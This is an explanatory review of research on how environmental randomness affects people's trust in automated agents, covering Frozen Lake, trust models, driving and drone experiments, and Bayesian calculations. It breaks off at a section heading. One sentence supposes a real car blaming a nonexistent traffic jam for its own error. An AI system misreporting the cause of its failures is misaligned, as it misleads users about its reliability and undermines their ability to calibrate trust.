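# How randomness in the task environment affects people's trust in an assisting agent

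## What do trust, intervention and a random environment mean here?

An assisting agent is a machine or program that acts on someone's behalf, such as an autopilot, a warehouse robot, a self-driving car or software that books a trip. For some forty years, psychologists and engineers have studied when people trust such agents and when they switch them off. In much of that research, they vary the agent's quality by giving one group a reliable version and another a faulty one. But randomness in the surroundings can also cause bad results. A car that brakes correctly can still slide on ice, and a sound forecast can still turn out wrong. The person relying on the agent sees the bad result and has to decide what caused it. Researchers have written much less about whether this kind of randomness lowers trust, and how much of any drop is reasonable.

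### A lake of ice

A small computer game makes the terms concrete. In Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a common exercise for programs that learn by trial and error, an agent crosses a grid of ice from a start (S) to a goal (G) and must keep out of the holes (H). F marks safe ice. The smaller of the two ready-made maps has sixteen squares:

```
SFFF
FHFH
FFFH
HFFG
```

The agent's state is the square it stands on. Its four actions are to steer left, down, right or up. A policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The game uses a table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance of landing on each possible next square for every square and action. Kibo School's teaching page *Value Iteration Frozen Lake Example* shows where the program stores this table.

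With slipperiness off, the lake is deterministic, meaning the same action on the same square always has the same result. The six moves down, down, right, right, down, right always reach the goal. With slipperiness on, the lake is stochastic. The agent goes where it steers with a fixed probability and otherwise slides to one side or the other with equal probability. By default, it goes where it steers only a third of the time, and each sideways slide also has a probability of one third. If the designer raises the agent's probability of going where it steers to three quarters, each sideways slide has a probability of one eighth.

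If each move slips with probability p, independently of the others, then n moves all go as steered with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one slips with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 5 percent, a slip occurs on 26 percent of six-move routes. The larger map needs at least fourteen moves, and a slip occurs on 51 percent of routes of that length. At p = 25 percent, a slip occurs on 82 percent of even the six-move routes.

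A slip does not always end in a hole, but four of the moves on the six-move route have a hole to one side, and this changes which way it is best to steer. The square just below the start has a hole on its right. Under the default setting, an agent that steers down from there slides into the hole one time in three, but one that steers left, against the bank, can only stay put or slide up or down. From the square between the two holes in the second row, steering up or down lands the agent in a hole two times in three, while steering straight at one of the holes does so only one time in three. Steering at the bank and steering at a hole are the best moves available from these squares, but an onlooker who does not know how the ice works would take both for blunders.

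Based on the transition probabilities for the default lake, the best possible policy has a 14/17 chance of reaching the goal, about 82 percent, if it has unlimited moves. The game stops each attempt after 100 moves, which lowers the figure. Policy quality is how close the agent's choices come to the best ones available, and the success rate is the share of attempts that end well. An agent with perfect policy quality would therefore still fail in nearly one attempt in five, even with unlimited moves.

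### Other things that look like bad luck

When a user sees the agent fall through the ice, the cause may be randomness in the environment. Three other situations can look the same to the user.

| Situation | On the ice | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Random environment | The agent steers right and slides down | The same command on the same square has different results, in steady proportions |
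| Agent that acts randomly | On dry ice, the agent steers right on one visit to a square and down on the next | The commands vary, but each command always has its own result |
| Fixed hazard that nobody can see | One square has thin ice under the snow | Failures recur at the same place |
| Environment whose rules change | A thaw sets in and slips become more common | The proportions drift, and old experience misleads |

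A user cannot tell these apart after a single fall. The user needs to see repeated visits to the same square, and to know which direction the agent chose as well as where it went. Chance can also act only once, as when the Farama Foundation program draws a new map and scatters holes at random that then stay in place. For a user who cannot see the map, such a hole is a hidden hazard. A good agent should learn to avoid it after enough attempts, but no agent can learn to prevent slips. If the agent picks its moves partly at random, the variation comes from its policy, so the user has some reason to blame the agent for the results.

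### Trust and its match with ability

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people and automation, defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This is the most widely adopted definition in the field, according to *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023). Without uncertainty about the agent and something to lose, certainty and control take the place of trust (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021, *Measurement of Trust in Automation*). On the dry lake, an agent with a fixed policy leaves almost no uncertainty, because after one crossing the user knows how every later one will go. On the slippery lake, the user remains uncertain about the next crossing no matter how many they have watched.

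Lee and See also divided the information that trust can be based on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its reliability. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for. On a slippery lake, performance is harder to judge because results depend on luck as well as steering. The user can still judge process, as long as they can see which way the agent steered and know why.

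Calibration is the match between a user's trust and what the agent can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the agent's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also use the term resolution for how finely trust follows differences in capability. Someone who gives the same trust rating to an agent that crosses half the time and to one that crosses four times in five has poor resolution.

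But "what the agent can do" is ambiguous on ice. It might mean the quality of the agent's policy, which the weather does not affect, or its success rate on this particular lake, which the weather lowers. Lee and See lean towards the second reading. They hold that trust should adjust when a change of context affects what the automation can achieve, and they call a user's sensitivity to such changes temporal specificity. Some loss of trust on slippery ice is therefore good calibration. A user is right to expect the best policy to complete about four in five crossings of the default lake, and would be wrong only to conclude from a failed crossing that the agent steers badly. Bayes' rule for revising beliefs on new evidence can be used to work out how far a single failure should shift either judgement.

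### Three layers, and where the environment enters

The psychologists Hoff and Bashir reviewed the experiments that followed Lee and See's article and divided trust into three layers. One is dispositional trust, a person's general tendency to trust automation, which exists before any contact with the agent. Walker and colleagues list age, gender, culture and personality among its sources. The state of the ice does not directly affect it.

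Situational trust is trust in a specific situation at a specific time. It depends on the environment, including weather, light and road conditions, and on the user's own condition, such as self-confidence. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, note that it can shift with things that have no direct connection to the agent or its performance. For example, a user who sees wet ice may trust the agent less before the agent has even moved.

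Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience of the system. Some of it forms before use, from manuals or hearsay, and the rest develops during use. The environment affects learned trust through results. The outcome of each crossing of the slippery lake depends on both the agent and the ice, and the user has to work out how much each contributed. Beliefs about the task's difficulty affect that judgment. In earlier experiments cited by Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, people judged automation more harshly for failing at easy tasks than at hard ones, so the same fall should reduce trust in the agent more if the lake looks dry.

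An early mathematical model of learned trust makes no such division. In the early 1990s the engineers Lee and Moray had people run a simulated juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rate their trust from 1 to 10 after each. In the notation of Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, the model they fitted was

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t).

T is trust on trial t, P is the plant's performance and F is the occurrence of a fault. The A terms are weights, the φ terms set how much the previous trial still counts, and a(t) is random noise. Trust carries over from trial to trial, so a fault affects trust beyond the trial on which it happens. Because the equation has a single fault term, a fault changes trust by the same amount whether the machine or something outside it caused the fault.

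Walker and colleagues object that Hoff and Bashir do not clearly distinguish situational from learned trust, and that researchers use the two terms interchangeably. The distinction matters in random environments. Suppose a user watches several unlucky crossings on slippery ice and then meets the same agent on dry ice. If trust recovers at once, the drop was situational, and quite possibly justified. If the user stays wary, the bad luck has lowered learned trust, just as bad steering would.

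### From attitude to behaviour

Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the task to the agent or following its advice. Intervention is the opposite behaviour, in which the user overrides, corrects or takes over from the agent. It makes most sense to measure intervention as a rate per opportunity, because an agent that takes forty moves to slide across ice gives its user many more chances to step in than one that crosses in six. A raw count would therefore rise on slippery ice even if the user's readiness to intervene had not changed. Self-confidence is the user's belief in their own ability to do the task without the agent.

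Kohn and colleagues found thirty measures of trust in the literature, sixteen of them forms of self-report and nine behavioural. The most popular questionnaire with a named source is a twelve-item checklist, which is known to be biased towards positive answers. Researchers usually give it at the end of a block of trials. Even more often, they write their own scales, which are often a single question about how much the participant trusts the system. They can ask a question that short after every trial, for instance with a slider.

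The timing of a trust measurement matters when results are partly luck. *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* points out that ratings given after a task can reflect how it turned out. A participant who fills in the form just after a fall may mark down a whole session of good steering. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) instead tracked trust from moment to moment. Seventy-five participants each did 40 trials of a memory test, in which they picked the image they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid and then gave a final answer. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. On a slippery lake, where even the best agent sometimes fails, this asymmetry could keep trust lower than the agent's success rate warrants.

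Some behavioural measures put money at stake. In the trust game, which comes from economics, a participant can send part of a sum to a partner, knowing that the amount sent may triple. The amount they send serves as a proxy for trust. If a participant staked money on the agent's next crossing, the amount would depend on their view of both the agent and the ice. It would show how much success they expect, but little about how well they think the agent steers.

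Takeovers are easier to observe in real work. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, watched experienced railway signallers at four British signalling centres for 90 minutes and compared their behaviour with their answers to a trust questionnaire. The automation set routes for trains, and signallers could set a route themselves before it did. They seldom turned the system off but often intervened briefly. Signallers who intervened more often differed from those who intervened less on some dimensions of trust, and the strongest dimension was how well signallers understood the automation. Laboratory studies had usually ranked reliability and competence highest.

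People's trust in an agent is only loosely linked to how they use it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes one experiment in which people's estimates of an aid's reliability did not match their use of it, and another, with a conversational bot, in which the researchers coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox" for this gap. An operator may trust the automation but lack the time to engage it (Lee and See), and a busy operator may leave it running because they have no attention to spare (Kohn and colleagues). Self-confidence also matters. One long-standing hypothesis is that people rely on the agent when they trust it more than they trust themselves. In *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023) fitted a model to data from 340 participants and found that this comparison does not cover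 every case.

Of the reasons a user might take over, risk is the most directly tied to a random environment. *Trust Us*, a paper on definitions, proposes that the intention to rely results from weighing trust against perceived risk. Slippery ice makes every move beside a hole riskier, so a user may take over there and still rate the agent's steering as highly as before. In an experiment that recorded only takeovers, this would count as lost trust.

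## Does a more random environment lower trust in the agent?

The few experiments that vary randomness directly suggest that a more random environment lowers trust in the agent. People report less trust in it when more of its moves go astray. But most of the loss of trust follows failures that people can blame on the agent. The evidence that a random environment lowers trust in an agent that isn't at fault is much weaker and comes largely from one experiment with 16 participants.

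### A car that misses its turns

In *Trust Dynamics in Human-AV (Automated Vehicle) Interaction*, Luo, Chu and Yang (2020) had 16 people ride as passengers in a simulated automated car as it crossed a 3D city to a destination. The participants were 25 years old on average, and all but one had a driving licence. The researchers modelled the trip as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for problems like the frozen lake, and computed the best policy. The car went in its planned direction at most junctions, but at others something stopped it and it had to plan a new route from wherever it ended up.

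The researchers varied how often and why the car missed its planned direction. The chance of a miss at each junction was 40 percent on half the rides and 15 percent on the other half. The cause was either external (a traffic jam or a road block) or internal (an error in the car's sensors). The program picked the cause of each miss at random with equal odds, so a ride could include both kinds. Each participant took four rides, one at each level of randomness on each of two routes, and the researchers balanced the order across participants.

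Before riding, participants spent at least ten minutes studying the city map and 28 pairs of alternative routes with their lengths marked, which helped them recognise a long detour. During the ride, a display showed the direction the car planned to take at each junction, and a small map showed the abandoned route beside the new one. After a miss, a spoken and written message gave the cause. Participants therefore knew both what the car had tried to do and what had happened. They reported their trust on a slider after every junction and answered a trust questionnaire after every ride.

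Trust was lower on the 40 percent rides by both measures. For the questionnaire, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in a thousand times, and for the slider less often still. The slider also shows how trust changed from one junction to the next:

| What happened at the junction | Average change in trust (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| The car went as planned | +3.31 ± 0.34 |
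| The car missed its planned direction, all causes | −6.37 ± 0.78 |
| Missed because of a traffic jam or road block | −0.91 ± 0.68 |
| Missed because of a sensor error | −11.35 ± 1.28 |

A miss lowered trust about twice as much as a planned move raised it. The cause of the miss made a far bigger difference. A sensor error lowered trust about twelve times as much as a jam or road block, which may not have lowered it at all. This comparison is the best controlled part of the experiment because the cause of each miss was random, so the same people on the same rides met similar detours with different announced causes.

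Longer detours also reduced trust more, though the effect was only just statistically significant (p = .046, against the usual threshold of .05). Luo and colleagues interpret it as outcome bias, the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it happens to turn out badly.

### How much of the loss comes from the surroundings?

Half of the misses were sensor errors, so raising the chance of a miss from 15 to 40 percent also raised the chance of a sensor error from 7.5 to 20 percent per junction. Although the car followed the best policy on every ride, some of the lost trust was therefore a response to its less reliable sensors.

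The averages in the table allow a rough estimate of how much. If m is the chance of a miss and s is the share of misses that come from sensor errors, the expected change in trust per junction is

3.31(1 − m) − m[11.35s + 0.91(1 − s)].

With causes split evenly, the average miss costs 6.13 points. (The measured average of 6.37 is slightly higher, which suggests that sensor errors made up slightly more than half of the misses.) On the 40 percent rides the expected change is then 0.60 × 3.31 − 0.40 × 6.13, or about −0.5 per junction. On the 15 percent rides it is 0.85 × 3.31 − 0.15 × 6.13, or about +1.9. The same formula gives figures for rides that nobody took, on which every miss has the same kind of cause:

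| Cause of the misses | Change per junction at 15% | Change per junction at 40% | Chance of a miss above which trust falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half external, half sensor errors | +1.9 | −0.5 | 35% |
| All external | +2.7 | +1.6 | 78% |
| All sensor errors | +1.1 | −2.6 | 23% |

On these figures, trust would keep growing even if traffic jams and road blocks disrupted two in five junctions. At that rate, trust would shrink only if sensor errors caused much of the disruption.

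With causes split evenly, the trust gap between the two kinds of ride is about 2.4 points per junction. Drops after sensor errors account for 60 percent of it, and drops after jams and road blocks for 5 percent. The remaining 35 percent comes from planned moves that never took place and so earned no trust. An external event barely lowers trust, but it replaces a success that would have raised it. A passenger in a city full of jams could therefore end up trusting the car less than a passenger on empty roads.

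The calculation is only illustrative. It pools both levels of randomness and both routes, and it assumes that a jam or a sensor error has the same effect whatever came before. Trust cannot rise by 1.9 points per junction for long, because the slider has a maximum. Passengers may also have blamed the car less for jams partly because they could compare them with sensor errors. If jams blocked 40 percent of junctions and nothing else went wrong, passengers might start to blame the car's planning for driving into them.

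### What the experiment leaves out

None of the rides was fully deterministic. Even with a 15 percent chance of a miss at each junction, a ride of 20 junctions has a 96 percent chance of at least one miss. The experiment therefore compares a lot of randomness with somewhat less, and cannot show how going from none to a little would affect trust. That first step might matter more than any later one, since a passenger who has never seen a miss may not expect any.

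*Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025), a driving-simulator experiment, tested automation that was reliable 100, 75 or 50 percent of the time. Users trusted it more when it was more reliable. But the failures were false alarms and misses by the automation itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would trust a good agent less in a more random environment.

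The passengers in the experiment by Luo and colleagues also could not take over, so the results cover trust but not reliance. They had little to lose, since a miss only meant a longer drive through a virtual city.

The simulator truthfully announced the cause of every miss. In a real car, the passenger would have to work out the cause or rely on the car's explanation, and the car might report a jam that does not exist. Luo and colleagues planned to add messages that might be false in later work. Without any message, a jam out of sight and a sensor error could look much the same to the passenger, and the twelvefold difference between them might shrink.

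The line between external and internal causes is also less clear than the messages made it seem. Luo and colleagues point out that when harsh weather causes a sensor error, passengers may see the error as external. They suggest that presenting such errors as external could prevent a sharp loss of trust. But the car may not deserve that trust, because a buyer can reasonably expect its sensors to work in the rain.

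The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests suggest that there were roughly 1,400 slider ratings, about 430 of them after a miss. That is enough to describe these passengers' reactions in some detail, but it does not make up for having only 16 passengers, nearly all young adults.

Luo and colleagues describe their finding, that more randomness lowers trust at the end of a ride, as consistent with an earlier experiment from the same research group, which Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reported in two pages in *Trust dynamics in sequential decision making*. The agreement is some reassurance that the effect was not a fluke, but it is not independent confirmation, because Yang worked on both experiments. There appears to be no larger published experiment that compares a deterministic and a stochastic version of one task and measures trust in the same agent, although work on this question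 is scattered over several fields and one could have been missed.

### A drone that strays from its path

Trujillo's *Operator Trust Function for Predicted Drone Arrival* reports a small NASA experiment on a different form of unpredictability. Nine people each watched 15 runs, each 30 seconds long, in which a simulated drone flew towards a gate, a point in the air that it had to reach at a set time. Trujillo pushed the drone off its path using a simulated Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit whose output looks erratic but stays within known bounds. Such a circuit is chaotic, not random, but nobody watching can predict its output.

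The drone counted as reaching its gate if it came within 10 units of the right position and 5 seconds of the right time. Depending on the run, the path could stray by up to 10, 12 or 14 units and by up to 5, 7 or 9 seconds, and in one scenario it went beyond its bounds at the end. Three times per run, the participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the drone would reach the gate. Trujillo then fitted an equation to the final ratings:

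final rating = 36 + 0.24 × (rating at 20 seconds) + 0.21 × (rating at 10 seconds) + adjustments.

The equation subtracted 9 points for the largest deviations, added 6 for a participant's early and late runs, and added 0, 9 or 15 depending on the participant. People who felt little frustration and thought they performed well got the 15 points. The equation accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in the ratings. Small and medium deviations had the same effect, so confidence fell only when the drone strayed far. The full effect of large deviations may exceed 9 points, because the equation holds earlier ratings constant and large deviations could have lowered those too.

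The drop was probably justified, because a drone that can stray by 14 units is more likely to miss a gate with a tolerance of 10. Participants did not learn what caused the deviations, so it is unclear from the ratings whether they thought less of the drone or only expected a worse result. The nine participants' ratings also varied more from person to person than between the steady and erratic paths.

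### Teammates that move at random

If blame drives the loss of trust, randomness in the agent's own behaviour should damage trust especially badly. *“Good Enough” Agents* (Rodriguez, 2023) found no sign of this in a chase game with 104 participants. Each participant worked with two computer-controlled teammates to catch a faster target in a square arena, over 20 rounds of 30 seconds. Four times a second, each teammate calculated a point to head for. It headed for that point in its clean state, but in its noisy state the program first moved the point 0.8 metres in a random direction, a long way in an arena two metres across.

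The teammates were in the noisy state about 10 percent of the time for one group of participants and about 75 percent of the time for the other. Trust ratings did not differ between the groups and did not change as the game went on. The noisier teams made more catches, 3.87 per round against 3.50. One teammate normally ran straight at the target, which escaped by circling the edge of the arena. With noise, this teammate covered more ground and its catches rose from 0.85 to 1.26 per round. Rodriguez suggests that the noise made it behave more like the other teammate, which aimed ahead of the target to cut it off.

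Participants may have judged their teammates by results and seen no reason to complain, or they may never have noticed the noise. An average noisy spell lasted one second in one group and two in the other, and Rodriguez thinks people may not have perceived the difference. Participants answered only two questionnaire items about trust, three times during the game, so the null result cannot rule out a modest loss of trust. The gain in catches is also less certain than it looks, because the statistical test counted each of the 2,080 rounds as a separate observation although each person played 20 of them.

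In the simulated car, every sensor error sent the car the wrong way and came with a message that named the fault. In the game, the noisy teammates behaved erratically, but no message pointed this out and it didn't harm the team. Erratic movement alone may therefore not lower trust much.

### Uncertainty that does not make the agent fail

A random environment can also make the user's task harder without changing the agent's work. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, ran two experiments of this kind, each with 54 participants. Participants clicked to reveal facts about two options, one at a time, for as long as they wanted, and then chose between the options. An assistant built on the language model GPT-4o mini summarised the notes they typed. Some participants received summaries of the gist, others received summaries that kept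 the details, and a control group had no assistant.

All participants worked in three environments. In the most predictable one, the facts came in descending order of importance. In the intermediate one, moderately important facts came first, then less important ones, and then the most important, so anyone who stopped early missed the most important facts. In the most uncertain one, the facts came in random order.

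Participants in the second experiment spent 3 points on each fact and earned 50 for the better choice. As in the first experiment, people chose less accurately when the order was random, and the assistant improved accuracy most in that condition. In the second experiment, they also used the assistant more under random order, asking for roughly half a summary more per task, where the average was 1.6.

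This does not contradict the experiment with the simulated car, because Quan and Chin's assistant had little chance to fail visibly. It restated the participants' own notes whatever order the facts came in, so an unlucky search did not make the assistant look worse. Asking for a summary is also a mild form of reliance, since the participant still makes the choice. Quan and Chin did not measure trust in each environment. They asked participants to rate the assistant's usefulness and ease of use only once, at the end, so the ratings could not show a difference in attitude between the environments.

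In the exploratory study *Examining Trust and Reliance in Collaborations between Humans and Automated Agents*, participants judged whether two images showed the same person, with a recommendation from an automated agent. Their decisions moved towards the recommendation under both high and low uncertainty. People who are unsure of the answer have a reason to take advice, which can counteract any loss of trust that uncertainty causes.

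### Weather that everyone can see

*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) describes an online study in which researchers varied the weather separately from the agent. Participants travelled through ten junctions in a partly automated car, some in sunshine and others in fog and snow. The researchers also varied the automation's reliability and transparency between participants. Such a design can show whether people trust a car less in fog when it is no more likely to err. But fog differs from a high slip probability because it affects how well people can see and how risky a junction looks, while the car may still follow its planned route every time.

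Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, tied the weather to the odds of success. Their online game had 400 participants and a drone that searched for targets. In each of five rounds the drone chose between two locations with different weather and different numbers of targets. Participants could let it decide or pay points to direct it themselves, and after seeing the result they rated their trust. Half of them believed that another person was making the drone's choices. The drone's chance of success depended on its capability:

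| Weather | Capable drone | Weak drone |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 66% |
| Rain | 83% | 0% |
| Thunderstorm | 66% | 0% |

A capable drone in a thunderstorm fails as often as a weak drone under a clear sky, so anyone who counts failures and ignores the weather will confuse the two. Participants avoided this mistake to some extent. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the ability of the capable drones at 0.52 and that of the weak ones at 0.29. The researchers had also made some drones cautious and others risk-seeking, and at the end participants chose which of four combinations of ability and attitude to risk described their drone. Among participants who knew they were working with a robot, between 53 and 70 percent chose correctly, depending on the type of drone, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

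Participants found the weak but cautious drone hardest to recognise. It tended to choose the safer location and so succeeded more often than its ability alone would suggest. Among participants who believed that a person was in charge, more than half described this drone as capable and cautious, and a quarter identified it correctly. The favourable surroundings made it look more capable than it was, whereas a slippery lake can make a good agent look weak.

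Xie and colleagues focused their analysis on capability and attitude to risk, and they do not report whether bad weather by itself lowered trust. Their participants rated the drone after every round, so one could in principle use the ratings to test whether trust fell less after a failure in a thunderstorm than after a failure under a clear sky.

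## How much trust should a user lose when results are partly chance?

Judging whether a user lost too much trust after a failure requires knowing how much they should have lost. Bayes' rule gives this amount, based on the user's earlier belief about the agent's accuracy and the probability of the result at each level of accuracy the agent might have. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses the rule as the benchmark for people's beliefs about an AI system's accuracy.

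### One failure from an agent of unknown quality

Suppose that an agent is either good or poor, and that the user thinks both equally likely. In a deterministic environment the good agent succeeds in 95 percent of attempts and the poor one in 60 percent, and every failure comes from a bad choice by the agent. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, which here are the probability that the agent is good divided by the probability that it is poor:

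new odds = old odds × P(result | good agent) / P(result | poor agent).

The good agent fails 5 percent of the time and the poor one 40 percent, so a failure is 8 times as likely with the poor agent. If the user starts out 50 percent sure that the agent is good, one failure cuts the odds that it is good from 1 to 1/8, and the user's belief should fall to 11 percent.

Now suppose that chance makes 30 percent of attempts fail, whatever the agent does. The good agent succeeds in 0.7 × 95 = 66.5 percent of attempts and the poor one in 0.7 × 60 = 42 percent. They fail 33.5 and 58 percent of the time, so a failure is only 1.73 times as likely with the poor agent as with the good one. After one failure, the user's belief that the agent is good should fall to 0.335 / (0.335 + 0.58), or 37 percent.

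| Attempts spoiled by chance | Good agent succeeds | Poor agent succeeds | How much likelier a failure is from the poor agent | Belief that the agent is good after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% | 8 times | 11% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 54% | 3.2 times | 24% |
| 30% | 66.5% | 42% | 1.73 times | 37% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 30% | 1.33 times | 43% |

The 37 percent is a weighted average of two possible beliefs. With a starting belief of 50 percent, there is a 66 percent probability that chance caused the failure. If it did, the failure is not evidence about the agent, and the belief should stay at 50 percent. If it did not, the belief should fall to 11 percent. A user who learns for certain that chance was the cause should therefore keep all their trust in the agent. The passengers studied by Luo and colleagues came close to this when traffic jams and road blocks diverted their car.

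Unlike a failure, a success is equally strong evidence of a good agent in both environments. In each, the good agent is 1.58 times as likely as the poor one to succeed, because chance in this example only turns successes into failures. If chance instead replaced 30 percent of results with a coin toss, the good agent would be only 1.43 times as likely to succeed, and a success should raise users' trust less.

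The example also assumes that both agents lose the same share of attempts to chance, but part of an agent's skill may lie in avoiding hazards. On the frozen lake, the best policy steers toward the bank when a slip could end in a hole. If the good agent lost only 15 percent of its attempts to chance while the poor one lost 30 percent, a failure should lower the belief to 25 percent rather than 37 percent.

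### A user who ignores chance

Over many attempts, a user who ignores chance does not merely lose trust too fast. They end up with the wrong answer. To see why, take natural logarithms of the odds, so that each result adds or subtracts a fixed amount of evidence. This user relies on the deterministic success rates, and so adds ln(0.95/0.60) = 0.46 for each success and subtracts 2.08 for each failure, since ln(0.05/0.40) = −2.08. If the agent is in fact good and chance spoils 30 percent of attempts, the average evidence per attempt is

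0.665 × 0.46 + 0.335 × (−2.08) ≈ −0.39.

A user who allows for chance adds the same 0.46 for a success, but subtracts only 0.55 for a failure, since ln(0.335/0.58) = −0.55. Their average is

0.665 × 0.46 + 0.335 × (−0.55) ≈ +0.12.

With average luck, the user who allows for chance goes from 50 percent belief that the agent is good to 77 percent after ten attempts and 92 percent after twenty. The user who ignores chance falls to 2 percent after ten attempts, and further attempts make them more certain that the agent is poor. The agent succeeds about two thirds of the time, which is closer to the 60 percent this user expects from a poor agent than to the 95 percent they expect from a good one.

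With these two agents, a user who ignores chance still reaches the right conclusion eventually if chance spoils less than about 14 percent of attempts. Above that level, the average evidence turns negative.

Even a user who accounts for chance perfectly needs more attempts to recognize a good agent in a random environment. In the deterministic environment, the good agent supplies evidence of +0.33 per attempt, so the user should reach 95 percent belief after about 9 attempts. When chance spoils 30 percent of attempts, this takes about 24. A user who is still unsure of a good agent after a dozen attempts in a random environment may be judging it correctly.

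### Trust in the agent's choices and expectation of success

The belief discussed so far is about the agent's quality. A user also has an expectation about how the next attempt will go, and randomness should lower that expectation even if their opinion of the agent stays the same.

| | Deterministic environment | Chance spoils 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the agent is good, before any attempt | 50% | 50% |
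| Expected success of the next attempt | 78% | 54% |
| Belief that the agent is good, after one failure | 11% | 37% |
| Expected success of the next attempt, after one failure | 64% | 51% |

Before the agent has done anything, a user should put its chance of success 23 percentage points lower in the random environment than in the deterministic one. A failure should then lower that estimate by only 3 points in the random environment, compared with 14 in the deterministic one.

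If people rate an agent lower in a random environment only because they expect more failures, as Trujillo's participants may have done, their ratings could therefore be exactly right. But that doesn't necessarily mean they should take over from the agent, because chance may make their own attempts fail too.

### When the user does not know how much is chance

The user in the example knew that chance makes 30 percent of attempts fail. Someone who sees only successes and failures could not work out that figure. A good agent that fails 30 percent of the time because of chance succeeds in 66.5 percent of attempts, and so does an agent in a deterministic environment that chooses badly 33.5 percent of the time. A user cannot tell these two agents apart by watching more results, and needs other information, such as what the agent chose or how a different agent does in the same environment.

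A user who is unsure how random the environment is should revise their beliefs about the agent and the environment together. Suppose they think it equally likely that chance spoils none of the attempts or 30 percent of them. After one failure, their belief that the agent is good should fall from 50 to 28 percent, and their belief that the environment is random should rise from 50 to 67 percent.

These answers depend on the possibilities the user considers. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out that there is no unique Bayesian benchmark when people do not know how the information they receive is generated. In their experiment, 377 US residents estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise the estimate. About half of them were told how accurate the AI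 was and how often it gave each recommendation. The other half were not, so an observer could not call their revisions too large or too small without assuming something about their beliefs. Similarly, before calling a participant's loss of trust in a random environment excessive, a researcher has to tell participants how much chance is involved or ask them how much they think there is.

### Trust as a running count

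Real agents do not come in just two grades. A Beta distribution can represent a belief about an agent whose success rate might be anything from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, α and β, which work like counts of past successes and failures, and its mean is α/(α + β). Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, write the benchmark as

expected success rate = (S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f),

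where p₀ is the success rate the user expected at the start, c and f are the successes and failures since then, and S is the number of past results that the starting belief is worth. Someone who expects 80 percent with S = 10 should drop to 73 percent after one failure. With S = 100 they should drop only to 79 percent. Two people can watch the same failure, react very differently and both follow Bayes' rule.

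To estimate S, Biswas and Erlei's team asked 240 participants before each of three tasks what they would believe after a single correct or incorrect AI answer. Participants' responses gave a usable estimate in 440 of 720 cases, and the researchers set S to 10 in another 216. Measured this way, beliefs moved about half as far as the benchmark requires, although two thirds of the reported beliefs did not change at all.

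This benchmark is the success rate a user should expect. With the good agent and 30 percent of attempts spoiled by chance, it settles at 66.5 percent, which is the right expectation but understates the quality of the agent's choices. A user who knows the noise level can correct for this by dividing by the 70 percent of attempts not spoiled by chance, which gives 95 percent again.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned the same distribution into a model of how trust actually moves. Each success adds a weight wₛ to α, each failure adds a weight w_f to β, and predicted trust is α/(α + β). If both weights equal 1, this is Bayes' rule. Guo and Yang instead estimated the weights and starting values for each person. As α and β grow, each new result matters less, so trust settles down. For an agent with success rate r, it settles at

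r × wₛ / (r × wₛ + (1 − r) × w_f).

In a test of the model, 39 people each controlled four simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' images over 100 trials. The drones' own threat detection was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. The model received each person's first ten trust ratings and one more every ten trials, and it predicted trust with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee and Moray's older equation, adapted to the same data, had an error of 0.101. For most participants, a failure affected trust more than a success did.

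Like Lee and Moray's equation, the model treats all failures alike, even though Guo and Yang attribute the drones' detection errors to noise in the environment. A user who counts each failure double therefore underrates the good agent much more when results are partly chance. By the long-run formula, their trust settles at 90 percent in the deterministic environment, 5 points below the success rate. When chance spoils 30 percent of attempts, it settles at 50 percent, almost 17 points below the success rate and 45 below the quality of the agent's choices. If the user ignored failures they knew to be chance and weighted all other results equally, trust would settle at 95 percent.

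A random environment can make a user's trust unsteady as well as low. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a model by Gao and Lee in which new evidence always receives the same share of the weight, however much experience the user has, so trust may never settle. If that share is a tenth and trust simply follows results, the good agent's trust rating would typically swing about 5 points either side of its average in the deterministic environment and about 11 points when chance spoils 30 percent of attempts.

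Users may also learn from each other. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams, so that a person's trust in a robot also depends on how much a teammate says they trust it. Pooling experience should help when results are noisy and each person sees only a few of them. But if everyone ignores the role of chance, pooling would spread that mistake.

### Three types of user

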